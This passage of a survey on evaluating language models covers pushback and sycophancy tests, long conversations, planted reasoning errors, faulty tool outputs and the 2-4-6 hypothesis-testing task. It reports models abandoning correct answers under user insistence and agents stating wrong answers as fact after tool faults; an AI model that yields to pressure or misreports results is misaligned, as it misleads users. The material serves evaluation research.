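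Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist insistence. On a fact-checking task, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected its answers after a reference note also fell, by 53.7 points. The training would have looked successful to a tester who measured only how often the model yielded.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a test that combines a user's insistence and a text supplied as evidence in one question. The model's original answer, the user's answer and the text's answer all differ, so the final answer shows which one the model followed. But the text is deliberately false, so the test counts a model as stubborn for keeping its original, true answer, even though ignoring a false document may be good judgement.

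**When a bare challenge helps.** "Are you sure?" contains no evidence, but it can still lead a model to recheck a wrong answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when the gain outweighs the harm. Let a be the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of correct answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

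and therefore helps if a < c/(c + k).

Lee challenged Qwen3-4B's answers to multiple-choice questions, 66% of which it had answered correctly. With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, the model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its correct ones. At these rates, challenges raise accuracy if it starts below 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6) = 76%, and here it rose by 5.7 points. Limiting replies to 96 tokens mainly reduced corrections. The model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its correct ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

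The result is very different for two even smaller models. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, report that under pushback Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B changed about 42% of their correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. By Lee's rule, pushback would raise these models' accuracy only if it started below about 24%.

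The challenge may not have caused all the corrections in Lee's study. The model had to give its first answer immediately, so the reply to the challenge was also its first chance to reason. It might have corrected many of the same answers if the user had just asked it to think the question through.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measure the effect of pushback by replaying each conversation with only the line of pushback deleted and comparing the two versions. They ran about 760,000 such replays on eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning off or kept to a minimum.

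One task was to follow two counters through a series of arithmetic steps and say whether one of them passed a threshold. When the user asserted the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51.1 points. It wrote out a calculation in 15% of its replies when the user did not push back, and in 70 to 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When it showed no calculation under pressure, it changed its answer 98% of the time. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's rechecking from Haiku's yielding.

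On 240 short moral scenarios, the ranking of the models depended on what the user said. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. Neither kind of pushback made Claude Opus 5 change its verdict more often. The effect of pushback was nearly 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's repeated answers were already split, so it helps to measure run-to-run variation first.

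The typical mistake in a pushback test is to change the wording along with the condition being tested. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) compared objections made before and after the model answered. *PARROT* (2025), another pushback benchmark, summarises their result as models yielding more to the early objections. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that at the two mildest of the four strengths of objection, only the early objection named an alternative answer. They wrote late objections that also named one and tested three small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 49 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, the late one had more effect in three of five comparisons.

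SycEval also counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as sycophancy, though it reports those changes separately. About 58% of its cases counted as sycophantic, and most of those were changes from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the overall rate treats giving in to pressure and accepting a valid correction as the same failure.

Hiding the model's first answer can also distort a pushback test. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models given opposing advice changed their answers in up to 85% of cases when they could not see their first answer. They were more likely to keep an answer they could see, which helps only if that answer is right.

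### Long conversations

People often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and colleagues turned this into a test by splitting complete requests into pieces. In one of their examples, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies the other facts one message at a time, ending with the melting. A model that answers before learning about the melting will probably say three hours, and then has to abandon that answer.

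Splitting a request also rewords it, so Laban and colleagues controlled for the rewording by also giving the models all the pieces as a list in a single message. They used 600 requests from six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and summaries. They ran each request ten times per condition on 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, producing over 200,000 conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the user and decided which piece to reveal next. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, simulation errors disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of conversations.

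The models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average when all the pieces of a request came in one message, but performance fell by 39% when the pieces were spread over several messages. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two messages was enough to lower performance.

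Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the information. The table gives average scores on the four kinds of task with pass-or-fail marking.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, repeating the earlier pieces in every message | 65.3 | 61.8 |
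| One piece at a time, then a message with all of them | 76.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when it received the pieces of a task over several messages, with a final message repeating them all, than when it received everything in a single message. Forgetting the early facts can't explain that difference, so something in the earlier conversation must have lowered the score. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose complete solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those attempts.

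Laban and colleagues measured a model's ability by the 90th percentile of its scores on the same request, roughly its score on a good run, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the requests lowered ability by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, so they attribute most of the loss to greater variation. A model's good and bad runs on a typical split request were about 50 points apart.

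Whether a drop in performance counts as lost ability or lost reliability depends partly on how the two are defined. Suppose ability is measured by the 90th-percentile score. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in two of ten runs still scores 100 under the usual way of calculating percentiles. If it had succeeded in all ten runs with the complete request, its measured ability would be unchanged and the whole loss would count as unreliability. The results show that models can still solve most split requests on a good run, but they succeed less often, so their average score falls as their results become more variable. Setting the temperature to zero did little to help, reducing GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs from 41.0 to 31.8 points when the simulated user's messages still varied.

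Newer models still lose performance when requests arrive in pieces. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at temperature zero with 627 requests of the same six kinds. On a 100-point scale, the loss was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests but lost more points than GPT-5.6 Luna.

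Better models can't explain the whole difference between these losses and the 2025 figures. GPT-4o is in both studies, and its average loss across the six tasks was about 28 points in the original and 19 in the repeat, so the change in procedure matters too. Within the newer study, Luna lost about six points less than GPT-4o, which is better evidence of progress. Li and colleagues compared the split requests only with the originals, so rewording may account for a little of each loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which trains small models to handle split requests, instead uses the single-message list as its standard, because the list contains exactly the same information as the split request. Li and colleagues also scored only one conversation per request and model, so we can't tell from their results how much of each loss comes from lower ability and how much from variation between runs.

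The researchers tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the problem. They replayed the conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write only the final answer again. Scores rose by just 2.7 points on average. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes but 15% of the successful ones into failures. The largest gain was 22 points, on tasks where the model had to call software tools. Coding scores fell by 13 points, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful.

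Some of the rescued conversations might have succeeded on a second try anyway. To check this, Li and colleagues also regenerated the final answer with the history unchanged in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. Removing the earlier replies still raised scores by 36 points more than regeneration alone, though the 40 were selected cases. They also replaced single replies, and reran 60 of the replacements that had made the most difference. Even at temperature zero, only 43 of the 60 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs.

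## Testing recovery: planting errors in the reasoning and watching what follows

Li and colleagues' replay experiment suggests that a model's earlier replies can mislead it later in a conversation. The same can happen within a single reply if the model makes a mistake early in its reasoning trace and builds on it. Testers study this by planting a mistake in a partly written trace. The model has recovered if it still reaches the correct answer, and the error has propagated if it leads to a wrong one.

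### How to plant an error

An edit to a partly written trace is an intervention on the trace. The kiwi problem, whose answer is 190, can illustrate the procedure:

1. Collect a trace that ends in the correct answer, such as "Sunday's number is 2 × 44 = 88. Friday and Saturday make 102. The total is 190."
2. Split it into steps. Reasoning models usually leave a blank line between steps.
3. Change one step, for example to "Sunday's number is 2 × 44 = 98".
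4. Delete everything after that step.
5. Have the model continue from there several times, to allow for run-to-run variation.
6. Repeat step 5 with the original, unedited step in place.

A continuation that ends in 200 has propagated the error. One that includes "Wait, 2 × 44 is 88" and ends in 190 has corrected it openly. In a silent bypass, the model reaches the correct answer without mentioning the planted error, for example by writing "88 + 102 = 190" as if the 98 weren't there.

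The unedited continuations are the control, like reruns of the original question in an invariance test. They have to start from the same point as the edited ones, because a model's chance of success can depend on how much of the trace it keeps. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took traces in which Qwen3-4B had failed competition maths problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 unedited continuations from each cut. In the traces the paper shows, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but the success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low.

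The procedure works only if the tester can write the beginning of the model's reply. This isn't possible with most commercial models, so nearly all the edited-trace results below come from open models, most of them small.

### Why asking in a new turn is a weaker test

Showing the model the whole faulty trace in a new message and asking for the final answer would be simpler, but a correct answer wouldn't show that the model could have recovered from the error while it was still writing the trace. As Jia and Mu point out in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the model can instead solve the problem again from the question.

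Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how much difference this makes. He put the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message, and calculated a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the correct answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 20% when it is in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. In one example, "The answer is 3" follows the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?". The model corrected the error when it came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

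Part of this blind spot may arise because planted text such as "The answer is 3" looks like a finished reply, so stopping is the natural continuation. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, which forces the model to write more, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. Tsui attributes the failure to training data, because most of the ordinary training sets he examined contain almost no examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake.

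Models find it much harder to correct errors they make on their own than planted ones. When Tsui put mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4 to 11% of them. Models often make errors because they can't solve the problem, whereas researchers usually plant errors in problems the model can solve.

### Asking models to correct themselves

In early tests of self-correction in 2023, researchers asked models in a new turn to review their reasoning, and often found that correct answers became incorrect. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of model-written traces for five kinds of puzzle, and asked models to locate the first wrong step. The models of the time generally did badly at this, but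 when they were told where the mistake was, their results improved on all five kinds of puzzle.

Reasoning models have since become much better at finding the mistake. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) reran the test on newer models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. The table shows the percentage of times each of four models located the first wrong step.

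| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

The two Qwen models give the clearest evidence about reasoning training because they are the same size and come from the same family. Reasoning training helped on three of the tasks and made almost no difference on arithmetic and swapped objects. It also doesn't guarantee an improvement over older models. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a larger reasoning model, located 25.0% of the mistakes in logical deduction, well below GPT-4.

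*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that self-correction methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex tasks, but that reasoning models gain little from them and take much longer. The gain is smaller because these models already check their work as they go.

For ordinary models, finding the error is still the main obstacle, though not the only one. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examined four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, and attributed their failures mainly to not noticing errors while writing. Even when the researchers pointed out where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, which suggests that they often couldn't do the step correctly.

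### Seven kinds of edit

In their main experiment, von Recum and colleagues edited the traces of nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition maths problems that every model had solved, plus 231 science and 326 logic problems chosen in the same way. They cut each trace at about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length, made seven different edits at each point, and sampled eight continuations of each edited trace, nearly three million in total.

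In one problem, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the number. (The number is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) The table lists the seven edits, with examples from this problem. The last column gives the change in trace length for the median model, relative to its original trace and excluding the inserted text.

| Edit | Example | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
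| Correct step by another model | "the three-digit number is 500 + 10a + b" | +6% |
| Rewording of the whole trace so far | "Okay, so I need to solve this" becomes "To solve this problem, I need to" | −37% |
| Random characters in the last step | "If ;I wr{iteT a a5" | +18% |
| Encyclopedia text | A paragraph on the end of slavery in the US | +158% |
| Wrong step | A faulty calculation or inference | +16% |
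| False fact | A made-up rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9 | +20% |
| Start of an unrelated trace | "Okay, so I need to consider" how bias enters machine learning | +35% |

A problem counted as robust if at least five of the eight continuations ended in the correct answer. By this measure, most of the models recovered almost every time from every kind of edit. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and larger models generally recovered better. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also planted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between each one and the next. QwQ-32B's accuracy hardly changed (99.8% after one wrong step, 99.1% after five), while R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

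Models wrote more text when recovering, particularly after irrelevant insertions. After the encyclopedia text, the median model wrote more than twice as much as it had originally, and the smallest model wrote over seven times as much. Traces from Phi-4-reasoning-plus became about five times as long even after a *correct* step by another model, so dealing with the error can't explain most of the extra length after a wrong step. A control that restarts the model from an unedited trace would show whether restarting alone has this effect.

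Planted errors need checking as carefully as reworded questions do. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the wrong steps. In the example that von Recum and colleagues print for the problem above, it wrote that the new number is 500 plus the original and that this is 12 less than nine times the original, both of which are true. If many of the supposedly wrong steps were correct, the models had less to recover from than the results suggest.

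### Rewording the model's own reasoning

Of the seven edits, rewording the trace lowered accuracy most consistently, although it was meant to be harmless. Von Recum and colleagues think the cause is a loss of doubt. They had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each edit by whether they questioned the earlier reasoning, as in "Wait, is that correct?". In unedited traces, the share of such sentences was 0.153. It rose after the other edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. In the reworded traces, the share was only 0.068, and the models continued in the same confident style, with a share of 0.076 in the text they added. Most models also stopped sooner.

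The explanation is plausible, but rewording changes several things at once. It replaces everything the model has written so far, whereas the other edits affect only one step. It can also damage the content. GPT-5.1 judged 93% of the sampled maths rewordings and 92% of the logic ones equivalent to the originals, so some of the lost accuracy may come from missing or altered steps. A better test would use two rewordings that differ only in whether they keep the expressions of doubt.

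Von Recum and colleagues also tested doubt more directly by adding "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. This raised the share of robust problems by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was the start of an unrelated trace inserted at the 10% point. The gain was 3 points after a rewording at the same place and less than 1 after a wrong step. The models already recovered from most wrong steps, so they had little room to improve there. But adding this one expression of doubt also restored little of the robustness lost to rewording.

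### Swapping models in mid-trace

If recovery depends on the quality of the trace so far, a weak model should do better when it continues a strong model's reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues tested this by editing a trace at the 30% point and giving it to a different model to finish. The table shows the percentage of robust problems.

| Model that finished the trace | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
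|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

The result depended almost entirely on which model finished the trace. Using QwQ-32B instead of the smallest model to finish raised it by 31 or 32 points, while switching the model that began the trace changed it by about 3 points at most. However, all these traces had originally led to the correct answer, so even the smallest model's openings were sound before the edit. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a strong model can reach the correct answer from a trace that was already going wrong.

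The smallest model's 65% also needs the missing control, because it may well fail some of these problems without any edit.

### Difficulty and the kind of error

Recovery was much less reliable in Jia and Mu's experiments, published in September 2026. They edited one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through solutions that had led to the correct answer, then sampled one continuation from each edited solution. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles). On GSM8K they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other two they inserted misleading text, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

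The table shows how often the error propagated. The figures in brackets are each model's ordinary accuracy on the same questions.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

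For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more often on the tasks they found harder. But the kind of error changed along with the task, so Jia and Mu crossed the two factors. They planted misleading text in GSM8K solutions and changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The results for Gemma were:

| Planted error | GSM8K (easy) | Multistep arithmetic (hard) |
|---|---|---|
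| Changed number | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error propagated more on the harder task. Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and attribute 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. Their table shows a large exception on multistep arithmetic, where a changed number propagated more than three times as often as misleading text, probably because it corrupts the calculation the model is doing. On puzzles about logic or counting objects, changed numbers did slightly less damage than misleading text.

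The best evidence that difficulty affects error propagation comes from comparisons with the same format and kinds of error. Across 29 MMLU subjects, propagation in Gemma ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Difficulty here means difficulty for the model, so it could reflect gaps in Gemma's knowledge as much as the demands of the questions.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only reasoning model of the three, propagated far fewer errors than its accuracy would suggest. Jia and Mu attribute this to reasoning training, which teaches a model to check its work. A simpler explanation is that the model may have recovered by rereading the correct answer. Jia and Mu planted the errors in the solution that this model writes after its reasoning trace, and if the trace was still in the input, it already contained that answer.

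### Why the two studies differ

The near-perfect recovery reported by von Recum and colleagues is compatible with the 65% error propagation reported by Jia and Mu, because they tested different models on different problems. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, including one with 1.5 billion parameters. Those problems were well within the larger models' abilities, and Jia and Mu found that errors seldom propagate on such problems. Jia and Mu kept any problem that the model being tested had solved, even from tasks where it was usually wrong. Their Gemma and Llama models also had no reasoning training, while all nine of von Recum and colleagues' models did.

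The scoring widens the gap. Suppose a model answers correctly in 80% of continuations on every problem. If it passes a problem by getting at least five out of eight continuations right, it will fail about 6% of the problems. If the tester scores single continuations, it will fail 20%. Reporting the share of correct continuations makes such studies easier to compare.

The studies agree that early errors do more harm. In Jia and Mu's data for Gemma, 33.5% of errors propagated when planted a quarter of the way through the reasoning, and 22.5% when planted three quarters of the way through. An early error can affect more steps, and by the later point the model has more correct working to rely on.

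### Misleading openings

Models recover far less well when someone else's reasoning replaces the beginning of their own. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, started models' traces with one of four kinds of text:

- empty rambling, such as "Let me break this down step by step", with no content
- reasoning about an unrelated question
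- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- an incorrect solution to the right question

The researchers tested five DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on maths, science and coding problems. They first showed the models each text and asked whether it was useful. The larger models recognised nearly all the unrelated reasoning, but all the models were poor at spotting incorrect solutions. The researchers then placed the same texts at the start of the models' own traces. Accuracy fell with all four kinds of text, by up to 92% of its original value. A model can therefore recognise bad reasoning when asked about it, yet still follow it when it appears to be the model's own.

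Larger models were worse at recovering from short pieces of unrelated reasoning planted at the start, and Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other model families. They read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures in these cases. In 28 of them, the model carried on with the unrelated problem. It paused to reconsider in 29 of the 30, but only to check details of the wrong problem, so counting words such as "wait" would overstate how well it monitored itself.

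Telling the models to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Ending the planted text with "But wait, let me think again" helped most when that text was an incorrect solution or a complete solution to the altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

Von Recum and colleagues also planted unrelated reasoning, and their models usually recovered. But they inserted one sentence into a trace that already contained some of the model's own work on the right problem. Yang and colleagues removed the model's own work and often supplied a complete solution with a final answer, so the reasoning already looked finished. The amount of sound reasoning left in the trace probably explains much of the difference in recovery, and a tester could check this by varying that amount while keeping the planted text the same.

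### The trouble with labelling silent bypass

It is fairly easy to judge from the final answer whether an error propagated, but much harder to tell how a model recovered. Jia and Mu used a language model, Claude Haiku, to sort continuations into silent bypass, open correction and error propagation. For Gemma, Haiku labelled 94.5% of the GSM8K continuations as silent bypass and 1.6% as open correction. On MMLU, the figures were 41.5% and 36.3%.

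The 15,336 continuations in which the error did not propagate were then judged again, using four versions of the instructions. The share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The same continuations were judged each time, so the difference came only from the wording of the instructions.

In one example, the task is to evaluate "not(True) and False", and the planted step states that not(True) is True. The model continues with "False and False = False", using the correct value for not(True) without commenting on the error. Under the original instructions, this counted as an implicit correction, while a stricter version required the model to mention the mistake. The example is also flawed as a test item because "True and False" is False too, so a model that used the planted step would still have reached the correct answer. Testers should work out in advance what answer the planted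 error leads to, and discard the item if that answer is correct.

Two people labelled 500 of the continuations without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with each other on 97.4% overall and on every case of error propagation. Their agreed labels matched the judge's original labels in only 76% of cases, mostly because the judge had recorded corrections where the people saw silent bypass. The labels produced under the stricter instructions came closest to the human ones, so silent bypass was probably more common than originally measured.

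The human check also showed that the original labels overstated error propagation on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of its answers are words or option letters, and the scoring program had sometimes marked correct ones wrong. In a random sample, human checkers put the propagation rate at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. That is still higher than the 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K, but the rate rises less steeply with difficulty than the original labels suggested.

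The tester can avoid much of this trouble by recording three facts separately: whether the final answer is correct, whether later steps use the planted value, and whether the text mentions the error. Each is easier to check than a label that combines them.

### Wrong reasoning, right answer

A reasoning model writes its final reply after the trace ends, so the reply can be right even when the trace is wrong. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the traces of four open models. In one case, the trace carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

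Three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models recovered only in the final answer on 55 to 78% of GSM8K problems, and openly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered within the trace on 42.7% of the problems and only in the final answer on 20.1%. When a model recovers only in the final answer, the error still affects the rest of the trace, unlike in a silent bypass. Testers would therefore conclude that the DeepSeek models seldom recover if they scored only the trace, but that they usually recover if they scored only the answer.

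Phan and colleagues call this a hidden critique ability. The models might instead have ignored the trace and solved the problem again. To test this, the researchers hid the question from the model and, separately, made it begin its answer with "Based on my thinking above". In both conditions, the models still gave some correct answers after wrong traces. They also did so on newly written problems, which is evidence against memorisation. The models may still have solved the problem again, because a trace usually repeats enough of the question to work from.

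The models seldom recovered like this from their own mistakes. On unedited GSM8K problems, they reached a correct answer after a wrong trace in at most 1.9% of cases. But most of the unedited traces were right, so the fairer figure is the share of wrong traces that ended in a correct answer. That works out at about 5 to 11%, close to the share of natural errors that Tsui's models caught. Recovery from planted arithmetic slips is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will catch its own errors.

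### Faulty tools

Testers can rarely edit the reasoning traces of commercial models, but they can control what tools return. Each time an agent (a model that acts through tools such as files and databases) uses a tool, it has to reason from text it didn't write.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks and made one tool fail in nine ways, such as refusing access or returning only part of the data. The table shows the percentage of the 2,100 runs that had each outcome.

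| Outcome | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.6 | 62.9 | 33.0 | 18.9 |
| Wrong answer stated as fact | 5.5 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 25.9 |
| Reported failure or gave no answer | 26.9 | 18.1 | 48.4 | 55.2 |

Partial data misled the agents most. They gave a wrong answer in 38.3% of those runs, compared with 15.3% when the system refused access. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, but the agent had added up the rows it received. It could be faulted only if something showed that rows were missing, so each test item needs a clue that a careful reader could notice.

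Labelling behaviour consistently is a problem here too. Two AI judges sorted the runs into kinds of behaviour, such as drifting off the task, and their agreement was only 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement rose to 0.91 when they checked whether the final answers were correct.

Agents also sometimes report problems when nothing is wrong, and fail tasks even when their tools work. Kraishan (2026) measured both in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, testing six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 24 tasks in simulated systems such as travel booking and share trading. The agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it was an error message, and in 58.8% when it was a plausible but wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so the 58.8% figure greatly overstates how often they detected wrong values.

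The fault-free runs also changed the conclusions about recovery. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the simulated system in the same state as a run without faults. After a wrong value, agents recovered in 60.4% of trials. But two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so the wrong values had no clear effect on this measure. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. However, the measure misses cases where an agent leaves the system in the right state but tells the user something false.

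Reasoning versions of the models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary versions from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both recovered about equally often. The measure of noticing depends on what the agent writes, so an agent that silently worked around a wrong value would count as having missed it. The comparison also covers only three pairs of models, and the difference in noticing was clearest in one of them, Qwen3.

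Asking two of the models to check every tool result made no measurable difference to how many faults they noticed. More specific help has worked better. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a system that attaches a notice to any tool result that breaks an expected pattern. The notice gives the evidence and lists tools that might help, and agents completed more tasks with it. Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model and a program that compared the agent's answer with what the tools had returned. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Like the models Tyen and colleagues tested in 2023, agents make better use of a warning that identifies the error than of a general request to look for one.

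## Testing whether a system considers rival hypotheses

A system can reach a wrong conclusion without any error in its reasoning if it settles on the first explanation that fits and never looks for evidence against it. A tester can check for this by setting a problem with several plausible explanations and letting the system choose what evidence to collect. The choices show whether it tried to tell the explanations apart.

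### The 2-4-6 task

The best-known test of this kind comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. The students had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", and it stayed the same throughout.

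Suppose a solver believes that the numbers must rise by two. Here are three sets the solver could try:

- **8-10-12.** The belief predicts "yes", and the answer is yes. But "rising numbers" and "even numbers" predict the same answer, so the solver has learned little.
- **1-2-3.** The belief predicts "no", but the answer is yes. The belief is wrong.
- **6-4-2.** The belief predicts "no", and the answer is no. The solver took a risk, but the belief survives.

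As Wason pointed out, only a set that fits the rule but not the guess can eliminate a guess that is too narrow.

Six students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one announced no rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the task for language models, reports that 21 students eventually found the rule.

Wason divided the number of sets that conflicted with a student's stated reasons by the number that fit them. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more sets before they announced a rule, eight on average, while the others tried fewer than four. After Wason told students their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fit that rule in just over half of cases.

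### The task for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues grouped new rules into sets of four and chose three starting numbers that fit all four rules in a set. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, the largest is in the middle, they include both positive and negative numbers, and one is a multiple of 3. Any of these could be the hidden rule. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 turns. In each turn it stated its guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fit the hidden rule. A game counted as solved if any guess was right, so the models, unlike Wason's students, didn't have to judge when they knew enough.

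A test is compatible if the proposed numbers fit the model's current guess, and incompatible if they don't. Following Wason, Jhaveri and colleagues measured confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, as the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests. A lower ratio means more bias.

The study's count of eleven models includes three Qwen3 models twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off. The others include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none is a current frontier model. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every ratio was below 1, so all the models favoured compatible tests. Models with higher ratios solved more games, both among those that reasoned and among those that didn't.

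Two prompts borrowed from psychology made the models test more widely. The first instructed the model to pick a property of its last three numbers and propose numbers with the opposite property. The second instructed it to find two rules, one for sets labelled DAX and one for all the rest, labelled MED. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but their results table shows that these averages cover only the six models that reasoned. For the five that didn't, average success was 19% without either prompt, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

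The Qwen3 models cast doubt on the ratio as a measure of good reasoning.

| Model | Success, reasoning off | Success, reasoning on | Ratio, reasoning off | Ratio, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

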